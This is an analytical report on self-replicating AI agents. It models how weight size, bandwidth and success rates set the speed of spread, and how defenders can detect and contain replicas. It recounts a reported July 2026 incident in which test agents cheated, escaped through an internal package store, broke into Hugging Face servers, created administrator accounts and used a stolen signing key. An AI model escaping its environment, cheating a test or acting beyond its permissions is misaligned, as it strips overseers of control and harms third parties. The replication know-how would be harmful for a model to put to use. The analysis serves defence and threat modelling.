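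Removing a popular open model from a repository would take a legitimate tool away from thousands of people and have limited effect. Copies would remain on other sites and on the machines of everyone who had downloaded it. Most open licences allow people to republish the weights, and volunteers and companies routinely upload their own versions at different precisions. Every full copy of the agent would also already hold the weights, so the agent could go back to sending them from machine to machine if the repository stopped serving them.

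A repository could achieve more by removing models that people have altered for misuse, such as a version trained to break into computers without refusing. Such a version would have fewer users and mirrors at first, and the public would lose nothing if it were removed. But somebody would have to recognise what the model was for, and the repository would have to act early.

### Closed weights need a private source

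A loader can fetch only what somebody has made available, and no public repository offers the weights of Claude or GPT models. Somebody, or the agent itself, would first have to copy the weights out past the developer's limits on outgoing data and put them on a server that the new machines could reach.

Air and colleagues list the need to steal or recreate the weights as one of the extra barriers an escaped frontier model would face. They also mention ways around this barrier, such as running a smaller model instead. The replica would then be only as capable as that smaller model.

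A private source also has to supply every copy. If the model takes up 1 TB and the server has a 1 Gbit/s connection, one download takes 2 hours 13 minutes. Supplying 100 machines takes more than nine days, unless machines that already have the weights send them to others. At nine cents a gigabyte, the 100 downloads would cost about $9,000 in cloud charges. A large public repository would handle the same traffic easily, at no charge to the downloader.

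The private server is also a single point that defenders can attack, much like the 20 servers of Sobig.F. One infected machine is enough to reveal the server's address, because the loader needs it to download the weights. The hosting company can then disconnect the server, and its logs may show which machines have already downloaded the weights. The developer can give other hosting companies the hash of the stolen file so that they can search for exact copies.

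This advantage lasts only while the weights remain in few places. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked onto file-sharing networks about a week later. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it could not recall the copies on people's own computers. After such a leak, closed weights are as easy to fetch as open ones.

### What a thin copy depends on

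A thin copy that loses contact with its model becomes dormant. Its instructions and memory are still on the disk, and it can resume if it reaches a model again.

The thin copy's traffic is small but continuous. Suppose each request contains 20,000 tokens, or about 80 KB of text, and attacking one machine takes 300 requests. The thin copy would send 24 MB per target, so it would have to attack nearly 5,000 machines before its requests added up to the 119 GB of the Qwen weights. Caps on the volume of outgoing data would therefore hardly affect it. Restricting which destinations a machine can connect to would affect it more, because a web server that can answer visitors but cannot open connections itself cannot reach a distant model.

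In Guan and colleagues' scenario, the worm's first copy inside the company relies on models running on machines that the worm captured earlier, outside the company. Its requests to those models have to pass the company's firewall, so blocking them would leave the worm without a model. Once the worm captures a machine inside the company that has a suitable processor, it could run its own model there, and a block at the firewall would no longer be enough.

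The worm is also designed so that if one machine running the model becomes overloaded or unavailable, copies of the worm send their requests to another. If defenders disable every machine that runs the model, though, the remaining copies have nowhere to send their requests. Guan and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm. They reason that the surviving copies can redirect their requests, carry on and retake machines that defenders have cleaned.

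A defender in the Toronto network who disconnected the five machines with suitable processors and blocked access to models outside would disable the rest of the worm without having to find it. But missing even one could leave the worm running. If the defender has the same chance *p* of finding each of *g* such machines, independently of the others, then

chance of finding them all = *p*^*g*

If the defender has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of five machines, it finds all five only 59 per cent of the time. An inventory of the company's graphics processors improves these odds, because the defender can then check or disconnect every candidate machine instead of looking for signs of infection. The Toronto runs used a shared pool of models, so they did not test how well the worm would cope with losing these machines.

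The dependence also helps investigators, because a thin copy has to keep contacting the machine that runs its model. Once investigators find that machine, the flow records list the addresses that send it requests. They can also start from one thin copy, trace it to the machine that runs the model, and find the other copies from there.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers for processing datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and not intended for release, did most of this.

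OpenAI does not report that any model weights left its systems, though it does not expressly rule this out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cannot settle the question because the extent of the compromise was outside its scope. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is a 731 MB private set of test material, less than a hundredth the size of the 119 GB Qwen model. It would take about a minute to send over a 100 Mbit/s line.

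The agents left small scripts on the captured servers to collect commands and send back results, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. The scripts contained no harness and made no requests to a model, so they were not even thin copies. OpenAI's test had launched the agents, which did not multiply by copying themselves. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack after discovering a way to exchange messages. The incident is therefore not evidence that a frontier model can replicate, but it does show that a model too large to move easily can still do harm on distant machines.

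The attack also depended on the test continuing to run. METR attributes a sharp fall in activity against Hugging Face on 12 July partly to many of the agents' runs ending and partly to a lack of useful results. It does not know why so many runs ended at about the same time. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and could then act against the source. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, apart from one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It also moved the weights to restricted storage. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is tightening access to model weights more generally.

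No single company could have stopped the agents if full copies had been running on other people's machines. But central control was useful only once somebody knew the agents had to be stopped. They had regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them.

Stopping a model does not undo what it has done, either. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a stolen signing key and related code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to give themselves administrator access again. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A defender who cuts off a thin copy's model would likewise have to remove new accounts and change stolen passwords, because the next agent to find them could use them.

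The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory, an internal software store that OpenAI had set up so they could install packages without contacting public libraries directly. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and the agents found flaws that made it pass on other requests too. OpenAI closed the routes it knew of and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming. They later brought the 731 MB file in through the same store, so the route could carry more than short messages. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the environment.

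Changes to the models it distributes would have been more serious for Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. An intruder who replaced a popular model would reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards, and might also be able to replace the published hash. A company that records the hashes of its approved models on its own systems could still detect the change.

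On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the intrusion as an example and would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. That requirement could stop agents that run on a developer's own servers, including thin copies that use its commercial service. It would not affect a full copy of an open-weight model, whether the parent sent the weights or a loader fetched them.

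## How weight size affects the speed of spread

A full copy cannot attack another machine until its weights have arrived, whether the parent sends them or a loader fetches them. The agent also needs time to find a target, break in, install the inference server, load the model and check that it works. The longer the transfer takes compared with these other steps, the more weight size slows the spread.

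### The break-even size

At one particular file size, the transfer takes exactly as long as the rest of the hop.

break-even size in bytes = other time in seconds × usable speed in bits per second / 8

Air and colleagues give 30 to 60 minutes for a replication, so 45 minutes is a reasonable figure for the other work. The break-even size, at which the transfer takes as long as the other work, is then about 34 GB at 100 Mbit/s, 340 GB at 1 Gbit/s and 3.4 TB at 10 Gbit/s. The 119 GB Qwen model is far above the break-even size at 100 Mbit/s and well below it at the two faster speeds.

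The break-even size also shows how much longer the transfer makes each hop.

hop time with transfer / hop time without = 1 + file size / break-even size

| Weights | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 GB | 3.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.04 times | 1.00 times |
| 54 GB | 9.0 times | 2.6 times | 1.16 times | 1.02 times |
| 119 GB | 19 times | 4.5 times | 1.35 times | 1.04 times |
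| 1,050 GB | 157 times | 32 times | 4.1 times | 1.3 times |

Shrinking a file that is already below the break-even size saves little time. Storing the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits reduces it from 119 GB to about 61 GB, which shortens the hop by 38 per cent at 100 Mbit/s but only 13 per cent at 1 Gbit/s.

The break-even size grows with the time an agent spends on other work. The Toronto worm took about 33 hours per generation without moving any weights. At that pace, the break-even size is about 1.5 TB even on a 100 Mbit/s line, which is close to the size of Kimi K3, the largest open model in the earlier comparison. If an agent needed only 10 minutes for everything else, the break-even size would be 7.5 GB at 100 Mbit/s and 75 GB at 1 Gbit/s.

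File size will matter more as agents get faster at breaking in and installing themselves, because neither skill shortens the transfer. Copying 119 GB to another machine at 1 Gbit/s takes at least about 16 minutes.

### Success rate and doubling time

Many attempts fail, so the time per hop does not by itself determine how fast the number of replicas grows. Suppose every replica makes one attempt in each period *T*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average, 100 replicas then become 100 × (1 + *p*) after one period, and

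doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a *T* of 50 minutes, close to the average hop in Palisade's chain, the doubling time is about 58 minutes at Opus 4.6's success rate of 81 per cent. It is 2 hours at Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent and 10 hours at Opus 4's 6 per cent. An agent that never failed would double its numbers every 50 minutes, only slightly faster than Opus 4.6. At low success rates, halving *p* nearly doubles the doubling time.

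For very small *p*, ln(1 + *p*) is almost equal to *p*, and the formula becomes the one used earlier for Slammer and Code Red. *T* is then the time between two attempts, and *p* is the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. For Slammer, *p* was about one in 57,000, but the worm made thousands of attempts a second. An AI agent makes about one attempt an hour, with a much higher chance of success.

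The next table applies the formula to the 119 GB model, with 45 minutes of other work per attempt. The last column assumes that every failed attempt ends before the transfer begins.

| Success rate | No transfer | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s, failures skip the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 53 min | 1 h 11 min | 3 h 58 min | 3 h 33 min |
| 33% | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 28 min | 8 h 15 min | 4 h 42 min |
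| 6% | 8 h 55 min | 12 h 4 min | 40 h 23 min | 12 h 15 min |

On a 1 Gbit/s connection, success rate affects the speed of spread far more than weight size does. Transferring the weights lengthens the doubling time by about a third, as much as a drop in success rate from 81 to 55 per cent would. A drop from 81 to 6 per cent lengthens it tenfold. On a 100 Mbit/s connection, transferring the weights has about the same effect as a drop in success rate from 81 to 14 per cent.

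The simple formula assumes that failures take as long as successes, which overstates the effect of size when most attempts fail early. If a failed attempt takes time *a* and a successful one takes *a* + *b*, where *b* is the transfer time, the doubling time *D* is the solution of

(1 − *p*) × 2^(−*a*/*D*) + 2*p* × 2^(−(*a* + *b*)/*D*) = 1

The first term stands for a failure, which leaves one replica free to try again after time *a*. The second stands for a success, which leaves two replicas after the longer time. The size of the weights slows a capable agent much more than an incapable one, because an incapable agent seldom gets far enough to send them. The transfer lengthens the doubling time by 37 per cent at a 6 per cent success rate, and fourfold at an 81 per cent success rate.

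The last column fits the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model best, because most of its failures came before the transfer. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B often failed after it, and those attempts took the full transfer time.

### Comparison with Code Red

The best case in this model is a doubling time of 58 minutes, not much slower than Code Red's 37 minutes, even though the 119 GB file is about 30 million times the size of that worm. Code Red had to try about 12,000 random addresses for each vulnerable machine it found, and its small size did not reduce that number.

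The comparison overstates how fast the AI agents copied themselves. Opus 4.6 scored 81 per cent by installing Qwen's weights, not its own. Models that copied their own weights scored at most 33 per cent, which gives a doubling time of 2 hours, more than three times as long as Code Red's.

Air and colleagues also told their agent which machine to attack, while Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes includes the search for victims. If an agent needed five more hours to find each machine with a suitable processor, the doubling time would rise from 58 minutes to nearly 7 hours at an 81 per cent success rate, and would be about 14 hours at 33 per cent. Nobody has measured how long this search takes.

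Code Red's figure also comes from a real outbreak that infected hundreds of thousands of machines, but no experiment has measured how fast a population of full copies grows. Palisade's chain produced only three new replicas, one after another.

### Palisade's simulator

The Decoder's figure of 13,000 replicas in 12 hours came from Palisade's public simulator. Air and colleagues describe the simulator as an interactive version of a branching model, in which each replica can produce more replicas. Users can set the number of targets, the network speed, the length of time to simulate and the success rate.

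The paper does not give the simulator's equations or default values, but the growth model above reproduces the 13,000 and shows how much that number depends on the inputs:

number of replicas = (1 + *p*)^(12 hours / *T*)

| Assumptions | Replicas after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes per attempt, 81% success | 13,000 |
| 30 minutes per attempt, 81% | 1,500,000 |
| 60 minutes per attempt, 81% | 1,200 |
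| 45 minutes plus 119 GB at 1 Gbit/s, 81% | 1,100 |
| 45 minutes plus 119 GB at 100 Mbit/s, 81% | 8 |
| 45 minutes per attempt, 33% | 96 |

Air and colleagues' range of 30 to 60 minutes per replication gives from about 1,200 to 1.5 million replicas. Small errors in the time per attempt compound with every round, so a forecast of the number of replicas is much less reliable than an estimate of the doubling time.

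The table also shows why the simulator should include network speed as a setting. Adding a 16-minute transfer to each attempt lengthens the doubling time by only a third, but leaves about a twelfth as many replicas after 12 hours. On an ordinary office line, there are very few replicas.

Each of the 13,000 replicas would also need a suitable machine. At two data-centre processors per replica, they would need 26,000 processors that were poorly defended and within the agent's reach. If only 1,000 suitable machines existed, the agent would use them up after about ten doublings, and growth would slow well before then because more and more attempts would go to machines that already held a replica.

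### Growth in the experiments

The growth model assumes that targets never run out and that every replica keeps attacking at the same rate. Neither assumption held in the Toronto experiment, where Guan and colleagues found that the number of infected machines grew linearly at first and then more slowly.

An exponential curve fits these results badly. The worm reached half of the 33 machines in about five days. If it had grown exponentially from a single copy, it would have doubled every 29 hours and reached about 55 copies after seven days, which is more than the number of machines and well above the actual average of 20.4.

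The limited capacity of the shared pool of models probably explains part of this. Each replica also reserved a machine through a coordination service before attacking it, so that no other replica would attack it at the same time. Once 20 machines held replicas, only 13 were left to attack, so at least seven replicas had nothing to do. The remaining machines were also the hardest, because the worm had already taken the easy ones.

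Growth can be linear even when very little data has to be transferred. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads through the material AI agents share, without copying any weights. In groups of 30 agents, it infected about one new agent every two time steps with most of the models tested. How often the agents exchanged material seems to have limited the spread, rather than how easily an exchange infected them. Both experiments used small, closed populations, so they are weak evidence about the early stage of an outbreak on the internet, where there would be many more targets.

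If all the replicas get the weights from one source, the size of the weights can make growth linear. A server with a 1 Gbit/s connection can send out the 119 GB model at most 91 times a day. Five replicas that each try to copy themselves once an hour and succeed 81 per cent of the time need slightly more copies than that. From then on, extra replicas cannot speed up the spread unless they send the weights themselves or find another source.

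### Detection and response times

Defenders have to find and remove replicas faster than new ones appear. The 10-day median detection time that Air and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects it.

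If the median company takes two weeks to notice the agent, detection would come far too late to contain it. Even with a doubling time of 10 hours, 14 days would be enough for about 13 billion copies, roughly three times the number of IPv4 addresses, so the agent would run out of suitable machines long before then.

But the median comes from targeted intrusions that Mandiant investigated, which are a different kind of attack, and some of those intruders work hard to stay hidden. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false identities. Mandiant thinks the larger number of such cases probably explains the rise in the overall figure.

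Scanning networks and copying large files is likely to make a worm easier to detect. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden their worm, such as covering its tracks or limiting its network traffic. A malicious author might add such features, but they would not make the weights any smaller.

A worm also gives many companies a chance to notice it. Suppose each replica is in a different company, and each company has the same chance of detecting it every day, with a median of *M* days. If the number of replicas doubles every *D* days, there is an even chance that at least one company has noticed by the time there are

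1 + 0.69 × *M* / *D* replicas

With the 14-day median and a doubling time of 2 hours, this happens at about 120 replicas, roughly 14 hours after the start. If the doubling time is 58 minutes, it happens at about 240 replicas, after 8 hours, and if the doubling time is 10 hours, at about 25 replicas, after nearly two days. So the outbreak can be detected fairly quickly even if each company is slow to detect replicas.

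That estimate is too optimistic if many replicas are in the same company or on home devices that nobody monitors. The first company to notice also has to recognise that the intrusion is part of something larger and warn others. Companies do often learn of intrusions from outsiders. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that companies first found the evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2025. In most of the others an outside organisation told them, and in 14 per cent of all cases the attackers did.

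Detection alone does not stop the spread. If defenders remove a share *c* of the replicas in each period *T*, the number of replicas changes by a factor of (1 + *p*) × (1 − *c*) per period, and it falls only if

*c* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

To keep the number of replicas from growing, defenders would have to remove 45 per cent of them per period if the agent's success rate is 81 per cent, 25 per cent if it is 33 per cent, and 6 per cent if it is 6 per cent. This is equivalent to removing half of the existing replicas within one doubling time.

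*AgentWorm* (2026) makes a similar calculation for malicious instructions that spread between AI agents. Its projection assumes that each cycle, every infected agent reaches five others, people or automatic tools clean 5 per cent of the infected agents, and cleaned agents can be reinfected. Even for the most resistant model, where 40 per cent of attempts succeed, about 95 per cent of the agents end up infected. By the rule above, defenders would have to clean two-thirds of the infected agents per cycle to keep the number steady.

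Large weights give defenders more time to remove replicas when connections are slow. For the 119 GB model at an 81 per cent success rate, defenders must remove half of the replicas within 53 minutes if no transfer is needed, 71 minutes on 1 Gbit/s connections, and three and a half to four hours on 100 Mbit/s connections.

Some human attackers already leave defenders less time than that. Criminal groups that break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which carries out the main attack. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. A team that did so would have a realistic chance of isolating a machine before 119 GB of weights finished arriving over an office line. If it left such alerts until the next morning, the number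 of copies could double several times overnight.
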